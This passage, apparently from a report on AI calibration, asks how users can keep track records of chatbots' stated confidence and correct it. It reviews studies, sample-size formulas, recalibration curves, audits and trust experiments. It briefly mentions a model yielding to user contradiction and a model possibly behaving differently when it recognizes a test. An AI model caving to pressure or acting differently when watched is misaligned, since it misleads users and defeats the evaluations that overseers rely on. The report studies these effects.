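There is less evidence on newer models. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was generally more confident when its answers were right, but it was extremely prone to back down when a user contradicted it. Gemini 3 Pro was much steadier. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked neutral follow-up questions over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by three points on average, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely moved. The study also reports large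 changes in calibration error, but these are hard to believe. It used 15 questions per model, and a third of them had no single correct answer. When Gemini answered the same questions again in fresh chats, its error supposedly fell from 0.327 to 0.005, although its confidence hardly changed.

Later answers can also be better than the record implies. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) tested models that could look up more evidence before answering again. The researchers used the first answers to fit a map from stated confidence to accuracy. After three rounds of evidence, a Mistral model stated at least 90% confidence in nearly every answer, averaging 93%, and was right 79% of the time. The map turned the 93% into 56%, so an estimate that had been 14 points too high became 23 points too low. In very long conversations, later answers can instead be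 worse than the record implies. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model's confidence stays high even as it loses track of what came earlier.

### The wording of the request

Zhang and colleagues tried to persuade Qwen2.5 7B to change its answers to trivia questions, and so did Tran, using questions from the same collection. The calibration error of the model's stated confidence rose from 44% to 58% in Zhang and colleagues' study and fell from 50% to 38% in Tran's. The two studies used different persuasive messages and different ways of getting a confidence figure. A user who applied the record from one study to the other's setting could easily have corrected in the wrong direction.

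Small changes in a prompt's wording may be harmless, but larger ones matter. *I-CALM* tried five paraphrases of its prompt in each subject and found little difference in calibration. Hsiao's redesigned request for confidence reduced calibration error for every GPT, Claude and Gemini model in the comparison and spread their percentages more widely, so a "90%" in reply to that prompt doesn't mean the same as a "90%" in reply to an ordinary one. The spelling of an answer can also matter. When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, stated confidence depended on which accepted form of a correct answer they supplied.

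A record can become worthless when the format changes. For 20 of the models in the *Atlas*, Cacioli also had results from a test in which models decided after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. How well a model's confidence worked on that test had no correlation with how well its percentages worked on the exam. DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew 95% of its correct answers, yet its percentages had a respectable AUROC of 0.769. The two tests also used different questions, so the format may not be the only cause.

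### A new version of the model

The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four new Google models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. A user who switched to each new model and checked five answers every working day would have checked about 44 answers per model, spread over several levels of confidence. Users who can choose a version can keep the old one longer, but only until the company retires it.

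Developers rarely publish anything that would replace the lost record. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* lists reports on major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. Scale Labs does publish each model's calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Since models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, those figures probably overstate the error someone should expect when asking about payroll.

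On that exam, the data company Scale found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 stated 93% confidence on average and was right 8% of the time, while its successor o3 stated 55% and was right 20% of the time. Calibration error fell from 83% to 34%. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, GPT-4o's confidence was 60 points too high, while GPT-5.6 Sol stated 64% on average and was right 63% of the time. Someone who applied GPT-4o's 60-point correction to GPT-5.6 Sol would have put its chance of being right at 4%. The improvement wasn't general, since the newer DeepSeek V4 was among the most confident models in the study and had the lowest accuracy in one condition.

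Within some model families, though, part of a record may carry over to new versions. Cacioli compared the confidence that successive versions stated on the same questions. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.85 for Anthropic's models and 0.66 to 0.68 for DeepSeek's, but only 0.36 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The correlations for Anthropic's models were about as high as the 0.71 that Cacioli found between GLM-5's original confidence and its confidence three months later, with the same prompt and settings.

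A new version of a model may need a new correction even if its confidence figures are similar. AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798 between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, then stayed near 0.8 through two further versions. Cacioli looked at 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of them, and its confidence in the remaining errors was eight points lower, so low confidence had become a better warning of error. Gemma's AUROC rose more, from 0.565 to 0.771, but for a different reason. Gemma 4 corrected 83% of its predecessor's confident errors and was almost as confident in the rest. On questions that only the newer model got wrong, its stated confidence averaged 91%. A user who updated Gemma would see fewer errors but get little more warning of those that remained.

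Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, show why an old record can seem to work better than it does. They used snapshots of three open models from different points in training and picked out the questions that one snapshot got right and another got wrong. Across all *Jeopardy!* questions, how consistently Marin 8B generated an answer predicted whether it was right almost as well as a confidence estimator trained on the later snapshots did, with AUROCs of 0.886 and 0.890. On the questions where the model's knowledge had changed, the consistency measure fell to 0.760 and the estimator to 0.825. Estimators trained only on earlier snapshots also fell short on these questions. Most knowledge carries over from one snapshot to the next, so overall scores mostly reflect what hasn't changed and can hide that an old record is least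 reliable for what the new version has just learned or forgotten.

### Tests and ordinary use

Published tests can supply thousands of checked answers for a new model, but they differ from ordinary use in ways that affect confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks give the model all the relevant information at once. In a consultation, the patient mentions symptoms one at a time, and the model's confidence should change along the way. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that medical image models become less well calibrated when the data differ from the original test data. People also tend to ask a chatbot what they don't already know, so their questions may be more obscure than those in a test.

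A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. If it states its confidence more carefully during tests, its benchmark results will overstate how well calibrated it is in ordinary use. The apparent purpose of a task can change a model's behavior too. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to guess the writers' ages in 15 sessions, and in 12 of them the prompt gave the task an institutional setting.

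Users can reduce this problem by checking answers to questions they really needed to ask, but they can't eliminate it, because a request for a confidence figure in a fixed format may itself look like a test. The figures they collect that way apply to answers requested in that format, and may not apply when the model adds "I'm fairly sure" unprompted.

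## What to record and how many checked answers are enough

A user's record may not apply to the next model version, so it has to become useful quickly. The number of checked answers needed depends mostly on whether the user wants a precise estimate of the chatbot's accuracy or only has to decide which answers to check.

### Estimating accuracy at one level of confidence

Suppose a chatbot's answers at one level of confidence are right a share a of the time, and the user checks n of them, picked at random. The share right in the record will fall within a margin m of a about 95% of the time if

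n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

When accuracy is near 80%, a margin of ten percentage points requires 62 checked answers and a margin of five points requires 246. The formula applies to each confidence level separately, so a user who wants ten-point margins at five levels needs about 300 answers, and more if the chatbot rarely uses some of those levels.

Comparing two levels takes longer, because chance affects both. Suppose answers are right 90% of the time at one level and 80% at another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard 5% significance test, the user needs

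(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² = 196

answers at each level, or about 200. Large differences show up much sooner. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the two levels were right 90% and 45% of the time, and about 14 answers at each would be enough to tell them apart.

Bolger and Rowe, critics of weighting human experts, put the number of judgments needed to detect a calibration difference of 0.1 at 1,546, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020). The paper does not explain the calculation. By the formula above, detecting a ten-point difference between two shares never takes more than about 780 answers in total, so the larger figure must come from a stricter standard or a different test.

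Practitioners use far fewer. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study, reports that Cooke's classical model typically uses 8 to 15 questions with known answers, and that adding more makes little difference to the experts' weights. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* justifies the small number on the grounds that scores based on about ten questions, though unreliable, should still expose very poorly calibrated experts. Likewise, if a chatbot is right only half the time when it states 95% confidence, ten checked answers will probably reveal the problem. A smaller fault can easily escape notice, as the earlier example of ten right answers in a row showed.

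All these counts assume that the questions are independent. Thirty questions about one tax form provide less evidence than thirty about different rules. Calleo simulated experts answering 30 seed questions with 90% ranges that were only 65% as wide as they should have been. A test with the correct false-alarm rate caught 65% of these experts when the questions were independent, but only 34% when the questions were related.

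### Enough for a decision

A user who only has to choose between relying on answers and checking them needs a shorter record. Suppose again that a check takes two minutes and an error wastes ten, so relying on an answer saves time only if accuracy is above 80%. If accuracy at some confidence level is far from 80%, a few checked answers will show whether it is above or below. If it is close to 80%, the record may lead the user to the wrong choice, but the mistake wastes little time. Relying on answers that are right 78% of the time loses 2.2 minutes per answer on average, compared with two minutes for checking them.

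This puts a limit on the cost of a short record. Let L be the time an unchecked error wastes, t the threshold and n the number of checked answers at that level. If the user relies on answers whenever the share right in the record is above t, the average loss from choosing the wrong side is at most about

0.17 × L × √(t(1 − t)/n)

per answer, whatever the true accuracy. (The 0.17 comes from the normal distribution. It is the largest possible value of x multiplied by the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x.) With ten-minute errors, the limit is about nine seconds per answer after 20 checks and five seconds after 62. For everyday questions, then, about 20 checked answers per level are enough to start using a record.

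For high-stakes uses, the table shows how many answers in a row must be right before a user can be 95% sure that accuracy is above the threshold, and how many the user must check if one is wrong.

| Accuracy to show | Answers needed, no errors | Answers needed, one error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

By the same method, 54 right answers out of 60 would make a user 95% sure that accuracy is above 81%, which is just enough for a threshold of 80%.

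*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applied this kind of test to eleven small models on two sets of questions, using 200 checked answers for each of the 22 combinations. Correcting the stated confidence reduced its expected calibration error to as little as 0.02. But only 3 combinations had a cut-off above which Shen could guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 20% of answers would be wrong. None passed when the limit was 10%, although one model was right on 91.8% of the test questions. The test is hard to pass partly because it must allow for trying many cut-offs on the same answers.

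Without an allowance for sampling error, a cut-off has only about an even chance of keeping to a promised error rate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that choose from a fixed list of options, in four fields with 1,000 checked answers each. Cut-offs based on the observed error rate alone kept to the promised rate on new answers in 20 of 40 cases, while two rules that allowed for sampling error did so in 39 and 35. Someone who only wants to save time on average can use the observed error rates as they are, but a firm that has promised clients an error rate needs a margin of safety.

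### One curve in place of many levels

Keeping a separate estimate for each level of confidence wastes data, because answers at "85%" also help show what "80%" and "90%" mean. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) calculated in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that reaching a calibration error of ε with B separate levels takes a number of checked answers proportional to B/ε². Fitting a simple curve through all the levels takes a number proportional to 1/ε², provided a curve of that shape can describe the model's errors.

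If the curve can produce any value between 0 and 1, nobody can measure its true calibration error from a finite record. Kumar and colleagues corrected an image classifier with such a curve and measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that. They solve this by fitting the curve first and then rounding its output to B values, which takes a number of answers proportional to 1/ε² + B. A chatbot that states only a few round percentages largely avoids the problem, because the curve then has only a few outputs.

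The usual choice of curve is Platt scaling, a straight line in log-odds. If c is the stated confidence and r the corrected figure,

ln(r/(1 − r)) = a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b

A spreadsheet can find the a and b that give the best logarithmic score on the checked answers. In the example of 100 answers, a is 1.14 and b is −1.17. The curve converts a stated 95% to 90% and 70% to 45%, which matches the record. It also converts percentages the chatbot has never stated before, such as 85%, which becomes 69%.

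Two of the policies for using stated confidence are special cases of this curve. If a is 1 and b is 0, the corrected figure equals the stated one, which is face-value reliance. If a is 0, every answer gets the same figure, which is blanket discounting. Depending on the record, the fitted curve can match either policy or fall between them. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* pulls a and b very slightly towards face value when there is little data. A user who prefers blanket discounting could pull a towards 0 instead, and the two approaches would produce increasingly similar curves as the record grew.

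In that tutorial's tests, cutting calibration error by about a third took 20 checked answers per type of question with the two-number curve, 40 with separate bins, and 80 with a flexible step-shaped curve. These figures are probably optimistic, because a language model wrote and labelled all the questions. A simpler correction reduced the error from 0.143 to 0.073 on questions from the same sets used to fit it, but only to 0.099 on questions from a set the researchers had held out.

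The simpler correction, temperature scaling, fixes b at 0 and fits only a. It needed ten answers per type of question in the tutorial, but it can never turn a confidence above 50% into one below 50%. That limit mattered in Shen's results, where Gemma 3 1B was right on 25.5% of one set of science questions and had a calibration error of 0.687. Fitting one number cut the error to 0.262, and fitting two cut it to 0.030. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective, and notes that it is a special case of Platt scaling.

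The formula doesn't work at a stated 100%, because the log-odds are infinite. The user has to treat "100%" as a lower figure, such as 99.5%, or give it a level of its own. If the chatbot often says "100%", a separate level is safer, because the fitted curve can depend heavily on the figure the user picks.

### Starting from public data

A user with no record can borrow from published tests by treating them as a number of imaginary checked answers. Suppose tests suggest that similar models are right 80% of the time when they state 90%, and the user decides that this evidence is worth ten answers, eight right and two wrong. The user then checks 20 real answers and finds 13 right. The estimate is

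(8 + 13) / (10 + 20) = 70%

compared with 65% from the user's own answers alone. The borrowed evidence fades as the record grows. With 130 right out of 200, the estimate would be 66%. It also guards against lucky streaks, since ten right answers out of ten would give 90% instead of 100%.

How many imaginary answers the public data deserve depends on how much accuracy at that level varies from field to field. If the average accuracy is μ and its standard deviation across fields is s, the right number is

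μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1

With an average of 80%, a standard deviation of 12 points gives a weight of about ten answers, while 5 points gives 63 and 20 points gives only three. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a fuller version of this idea, in which related subfields share a prior and each subfield's results then adjust it.

A track record from a different task should usually get little weight. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked language models how likely other models' answers were to be right, in eight kinds of task. A two-parameter calibration curve fitted on one task and applied to another worsened the Brier score in 34% of cases, compared with 12% when the curve was fitted on 16 answers from the new task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one leading commercial model they tested, curves from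 other tasks worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while curves fitted on 16 answers from the new task improved it by 0.052.

One-number corrections carried over better, and keeping a borrowed correction simple mattered more than borrowing it from many tasks. Corrections fitted on 24 answers from a single other task improved the Brier score by 0.147 on average and made it worse in 13% of cases. Fitting them on all seven other tasks raised the average improvement to 0.163 but made the score worse in 17% of cases. The 16 local answers still gave the best results, with an improvement of 0.171 and a worse score in 9% of cases.

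Afrin and Shihab also designed a formal test for rejecting bad borrowed curves, but it caught only 13% of them, even with 1,024 checked answers from each task. A user with a few checked answers is better off fitting a new correction than trying to prove that the old one has failed.

Borrowing was less risky in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), where curves from one set of questions improved calibration on every other set and occasionally did better than local curves. Borrowed curves did better when the model was only slightly miscalibrated on the new questions, which left the local curve little to learn from, and when both sets were miscalibrated in the same direction. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) shows the danger of borrowing a correction without checking the direction. Because language models' forecasts often lean towards 50%, the researchers tried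 a correction from earlier work that pushes forecasts away from 50%, with the parameters *a* and *b* set to √3 and 0. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

A single trustworthy figure can help too. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that forecasts whether investments will double in value. It gives half of them a 10% chance and the other half 70%, for an average of 40%. A weaker but calibrated model gives every investment 50%, so the first model's forecasts must be ten points too low on average. To improve the Brier score, their method adds ten points to each forecast, giving 20% and 80%. This is sure to improve the score as long as the weaker model really is calibrated.

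A published accuracy figure can do the same for a chatbot user. In the example of 100 answers, average confidence was 85% and accuracy was 72%. Someone who knew only those two averages could subtract 13 points from every stated percentage, which would improve the Brier score from 0.1795 to 0.1626. That is almost two thirds of the improvement available from the full record, and the user wouldn't have to check any answers. But it works only if the published accuracy holds for the user's questions.

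### What to write down

Each checked answer needs only one line in a log:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question type | Payroll, yes or no |
| Model and version | Full version name and date |
| Exact request for confidence | "How likely is your answer to be right, from 0 to 100?" |
| Stated confidence | 90 |
| Outcome | Wrong |
| How the user checked it | Read the official guidance |
| Picked at random? | Yes, one in four |

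The user should record the question type before checking the answer, to avoid moving an embarrassing error into a different category. The type should include the format as well as the topic. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the model's confidence was 22 points too high on questions with twelve options and 5 points too low on those with three to five. Pooling the questions hid much of the problem, and applying a single temperature correction to all of them raised the calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173.

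A log of this kind can also make a well-calibrated chatbot look poorly calibrated. The tutorial simulated perfectly calibrated confidence and found that 25 answers could easily produce a calibration error of 0.20 by chance, compared with about 0.05 for 681 answers. Small samples can hide poor calibration too. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) found that some badly calibrated simulated forecasters passed a calibration test until the sample was large enough to reveal the problem.

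The log should include answers for which the chatbot gave no usable percentage. Afrin and Shihab found that the share of unreadable replies varied between 2% and 11% when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. If the chatbot tends to leave out the percentage on hard questions, a log without those answers will make it look better than it is.

How the user checked an answer matters because checks can be wrong. Suppose a quick check passes every right answer but also a quarter of the wrong ones. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time will then appear to be right 85% of the time. If several people check the same answers, they can use their disagreements to estimate how often each of them is wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses such estimates to correct the measured calibration error.

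Asking a second model to do the checking is tempting, but it rarely saves much work. In Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, the correction for an imperfect judge is

accuracy = (q − f) / (s − f)

where q is the share of all answers the judge accepts, s the share of right answers it accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. People still have to check some answers to find s and f. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a model and a judge. On a text exam, only six pairings would have needed fewer human checks than checking a random sample of answers directly, and on an exam with images none would have.

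Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, which is only slightly better than a judge that accepted every answer would have done, since GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions. Relying on Claude's judgements would have taken about four times as many human checks as doing without them.

### Suspicious answers and random audits

The last field in the log is there because people tend to check the answers that look wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives a bookkeeper 100 answers with a stated confidence of 95%, and 90 are right. The bookkeeper checks only the 20 that look odd and finds that 12 are right. Of the 80 unchecked answers, 78 are right. Judging by the log, the chatbot is right only 60% of the time when it states 95% confidence, and a bookkeeper who believes that will start checking every answer.

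Statisticians call this verification bias. More checks of the same kind don't remove it, because the log contains no evidence about answers that look fine. Choi and colleagues give a formula for what can be concluded from such a log alone. Here, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 12%, if every unchecked answer is wrong, to 92%, if every one is right.

The cure is to check some of the unsuspicious answers too, chosen by a random method such as rolling a die. If the bookkeeper checks one in four of the other 80, each of those 20 answers stands for four. Should 19 of them be right, the estimate for the whole level is

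(12 + 4 × 19) / 100 = 88%

Checking one in ten would take only eight extra checks, but a single error among them would count as ten and lower the estimate to 82%. Estimates from very light audits therefore take a long time to stabilize.

The best way to divide random checks among confidence levels depends on what the user wants to know. With 200 checks, Choi and colleagues could estimate GPT-5.5's overall accuracy to within a typical error of 2.5 points if they checked each level in proportion to its share of the answers. Checking the same number at every level nearly doubled the error, to 4.6 points, because most answers fall into a few levels. But proportional checks give a poor estimate of accuracy at rarely used levels, since a level with 3% of the answers would get only six of the 200 checks. Someone who wants a separate estimate for each level should check a larger share of the answers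 at rare levels, then weight each level by its share of all answers when calculating overall accuracy.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn the random audit into a rule that adjusts itself. The user checks every answer below a confidence cut-off and spot-checks each answer above it with a small probability g. Let α be the share of all errors that the user is willing to let through, and η a step size. Each time the user finds an error, the cut-off moves

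down by ηα if the answer was below the cut-off

up by η(1 − g − α)/g if a spot check found it

With α and g both at 10% and η at 0.01, an error below the cut-off lowers the cut-off by 0.1 percentage points, while an error found in a spot check raises it by eight points. The increase is much larger because each error found in a spot check represents about ten errors, nine of which the user never sees. The user can also use these spot checks, weighted the same way, to keep a correction for stated confidence up to date.

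The rule comes with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the questions or the model, so it holds even if the model changes. The share of errors that get through will differ from α by at most

(1/η + 1/g) / expected number of errors

With these settings, keeping the difference within five points requires 2,200 errors. A model that is right 80% of the time makes that many in 11,000 answers, so the guarantee is useful to a company that screens documents all day but not to one bookkeeper. The bookkeeper can still use the basic method of checking all the doubtful answers and a random few of the rest.

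### Who can keep a record

People who check every answer have already done most of the work of keeping a record, and verification bias doesn't affect them. If a chatbot states 95% on 60 answers out of 100, as in the earlier example, about 103 answers will include 62 at 95%. Writing down all 103 takes 17 minutes at ten seconds each. If each error loses the user ten minutes, using the log saves an hour on every further 100 answers. But one person collects few answers, especially on rare kinds of question and at percentages the chatbot seldom states.

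A team of ten bookkeepers who each check five answers a day will have 103 in a little over two days. But their entries can be pooled only if they are comparable, and colleagues tend to ask for confidence in different ways, bring different questions, and disagree about what counts as right. Asking for confidence in the same words and having a written rule for partly right answers would solve much of this.

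Independent testers can put thousands of questions to a new model in the week it comes out. *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an example of what they could provide, registered its plan before collecting answers for four additional fields and produced a report card for each. But testers lack the user's own questions, and their test sets can have hidden flaws. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option came first in all 817 questions, so always picking the first option would have scored 100%. After Shen noticed and shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.8%.

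Developers can best measure calibration in bulk. They can run old and new versions on the same questions before a release, and could publish how often answers at each level of confidence were correct. But they usually don't learn whether a client's deduction survived an audit, and they have a commercial interest in the result. A correction that a developer builds into a model may also not fit a user's data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* describes one such setting as "right for its own data and wrong for yours".

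These records work best together. A new user can base the imaginary answers in their estimate on a tester's or developer's figures, then correct the estimate with their own checks.

### Questions with no possible record

Some questions will never have a track record, because nobody may ever learn the answer or it may come too late. A chatbot's forecast for 2035 can't be checked until long after the company has retired the model that made it. Other questions come up too rarely. Someone who asks a certain kind of question twice a year would need 31 years to check 62 answers.

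A new field has the same problem at first. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers corrected models' forecasts about biological data with a separate two-parameter curve for each type of data. They note that this works only where representative past outcomes exist, so it can't be used for a new kind of laboratory test.

No statistical method can make up for missing checked answers. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary fields in which the questions and the stated confidence look identical, but 25% of the answers are right in one field and 75% in the other. A method that uses no checked answers from either field must give the same estimate for both, so it will be off by at least 25 points in one of them. Kong and colleagues' method avoids this problem only by assuming that another source is already calibrated.

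When the stakes are very high, a user may also be unable to build a long enough record. A user who relies on answers only if they are at least 99.9% likely to be right needs 2,995 right answers in a row at a given level of stated confidence to be 95% sure that it meets that threshold. Few people will ever collect that many, so such a user has to keep checking every answer.

When users can't check an answer, they can sometimes check the chatbot's answers to similar questions instead. A lawyer who wants to know why a dead man signed a contract in 1987 could ask about other contracts from that time for which letters explain the signer's reasons. This record would be better than nothing, but it would cover only well-documented cases, and the chatbot may have already read the documents.

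## Whether people can make good use of confidence and a record

A bookkeeper who keeps a log can work out that answers marked "90%" have been right 80% of the time. The bookkeeper then has to act on the 80% instead of the 90% shown on the screen. People who keep no log have to learn from experience how stated confidence differs from actual accuracy. In experiments, people learned this well when someone told them immediately which answers were right, and hardly at all when nobody did.

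### Learning by experience what a percentage means

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge an AI's answers using only its stated confidence. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so watching the animation more closely could not help.

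The AI was "right" half the time in every group, but its confidence behaved differently. The table shows the share of correct judgements.

| AI's stated confidence | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the start and 19% at the end. By then, they were as good at judging it as other participants were at judging the AI with roughly accurate confidence.

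Participants found reversed confidence much harder to use. In that group, 44% were still judging no more than 60% of answers correctly over the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in the other groups. Li and Steyvers modeled each person's beliefs as a straight line in log-odds, the same line a spreadsheet can fit to a log of past answers, and let it shift after every answer. For the people who failed to learn, the slope ended up at almost exactly zero. They had stopped believing the percentages but had not learned to read them backwards. In effect, they ignored the stated confidence, although it could have made them right nearly every time.

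The confidence signal was unusually clear in all four groups. An ideal observer would have judged 97% of the answers correctly, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. In Cacioli's comparison of 33 models, Claude Opus 4.7 reached an AUROC of 0.85 on applied exam questions. If the confidence signal were only that informative, with the same bell-shaped distributions, an ideal observer would judge only about 77% of the answers correctly. Participants also saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 rounds. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten would have given them five, which is very little to learn from.

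People who learn from experience how far to trust an AI can also overreact to a run of errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a made-up question correctly. They saw its confidence before betting and the outcome afterwards. When the AI behaved normally for all 60 questions, people judged it correctly 89% of the time, close to the 91% possible with the best strategy. Another group saw the AI make five confident errors in a row after the tenth question. Their average bet was 5 cents instead of 7, and they judged the AI correctly only 78% of the time.

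In a follow-up experiment, people who had seen five such errors recovered their judgement before their trust. After the fortieth question they were right about the AI 90% of the time, compared with 92% for people who had seen none, but they were still betting 5.3 cents instead of 6.8. The AI had gone back to normal by then, though caution would have been sensible if it had really changed. A written log would have counted the five errors as five answers out of 60.

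### When nobody says which answers were right

Both of those experiments gave feedback after every answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues compared people who got feedback with people who didn't. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers instructed the adviser to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then adopted its answer.

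| Student's view before the fifth conversation | Feedback? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The adviser's record made a large difference when students received feedback. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right all four times (the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). The instructions had warned students that the adviser might not always be correct.

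The adviser was wrong in every one of those conversations, so the 67% is not evidence that track records help. The students had started out 95% sure of the right answer, and a good record made it easier for the adviser to talk them out of it.

The students' choice to switch was still fairly reasonable. If a student starts with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, then adds the adviser's four right answers out of four, the adviser's estimated accuracy is 83%. The students' own confidence deserved less weight than it seemed to, because across the experiments 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If the two opinions are independent, the adviser has about an 80% chance of being right when they disagree. Switching failed because the researchers had arranged for the adviser to be wrong that time. Any user who relies on a track record runs the same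 risk that a source with a good record will be wrong on an important answer.

The students also didn't fully act on the differences they noticed between advisers. Unsure students who got no feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet followed the two equally often. Even with feedback, students who rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 sided with it 61% of the time when they were unsure. Nobody paid them for accuracy, so they may have cared less about being right than someone filing a tax return would.

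Trust in the adviser generally started high. In a further experiment with a newer model and a paid online sample, the AI's first conversation with each participant persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. Users who get no feedback are likely to stay near that initial level of trust, which is much closer to believing the chatbot than to ignoring it.

### Showing people a record they did not build

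A developer or tester could display an AI's record next to each answer so that users don't have to learn it themselves. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 272 people who had to decide whether a Californian earned more than $80,000, given facts such as age, education and working hours. Each participant did ten practice cases and 40 paid ones, with feedback after every decision. Everyone except a control group had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

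People working alone were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw the AI's prediction scored 79.0%, and those who also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time scored 79.6%. Neither result was significantly better than working alone, and both were slightly worse than copying the AI every time. Information about the individual case did help. People who saw the AI's confidence in each prediction scored 82.5%, and people who saw how often it had been right about similar individuals scored 81.5%.

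Gurney, Behzad and colleagues report the same 272-person comparison in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article for clinicians. They credit the improvement to the AI's record on similar cases, which they call especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support preferring that record to plain confidence. The confidence group scored one point higher than the record group. Both groups followed the AI's confident errors more often than people who saw only its predictions, and the slight difference between them was not significant.

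The ready-made record may have done no better than raw confidence because participants got feedback on 50 cases. This gave the people who saw raw confidence a chance to learn how reliable it was, as Li and Steyvers's participants did. The AI was also a conventional statistical model, not a chatbot. A displayed record might matter more when a chatbot's percentages are badly inflated and users never see the outcomes, but the experiment did not test this.

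People also heed confidence that deserves no attention. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, then showed them advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label suited the advice (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one) and by two when it didn't. The label suited the advice on only eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, so the labels were barely more informative than coin flips and the sensible policy was to ignore them.

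By contrast, the largest experiment found that a confidence display hardly affected people's impressions. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a conversation about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or snake plant care. Some screenshots carried a confidence display, such as a label, a cautious sentence or a percentage ("85%" for high confidence and "30%" for low). On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62.

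Other participants saw icons for the answer's sources. The type of display had small effects on trust, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Participants were rating a single conversation that a stranger had with the chatbot, and someone who has to decide whether to take the drug might pay more attention to a "30%". In a survey of 1,000 users by the same researchers, asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

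Percentages may also have weak or erratic effects because people interpret them differently, as the researchers' interviews with eight users suggest. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several people changed their interpretation during the interview. A statement such as "80 of the last 100 answers marked like this were right" would be harder to misread, but it would have to be true for the user's own kind of question.

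### Explanations and bare percentages

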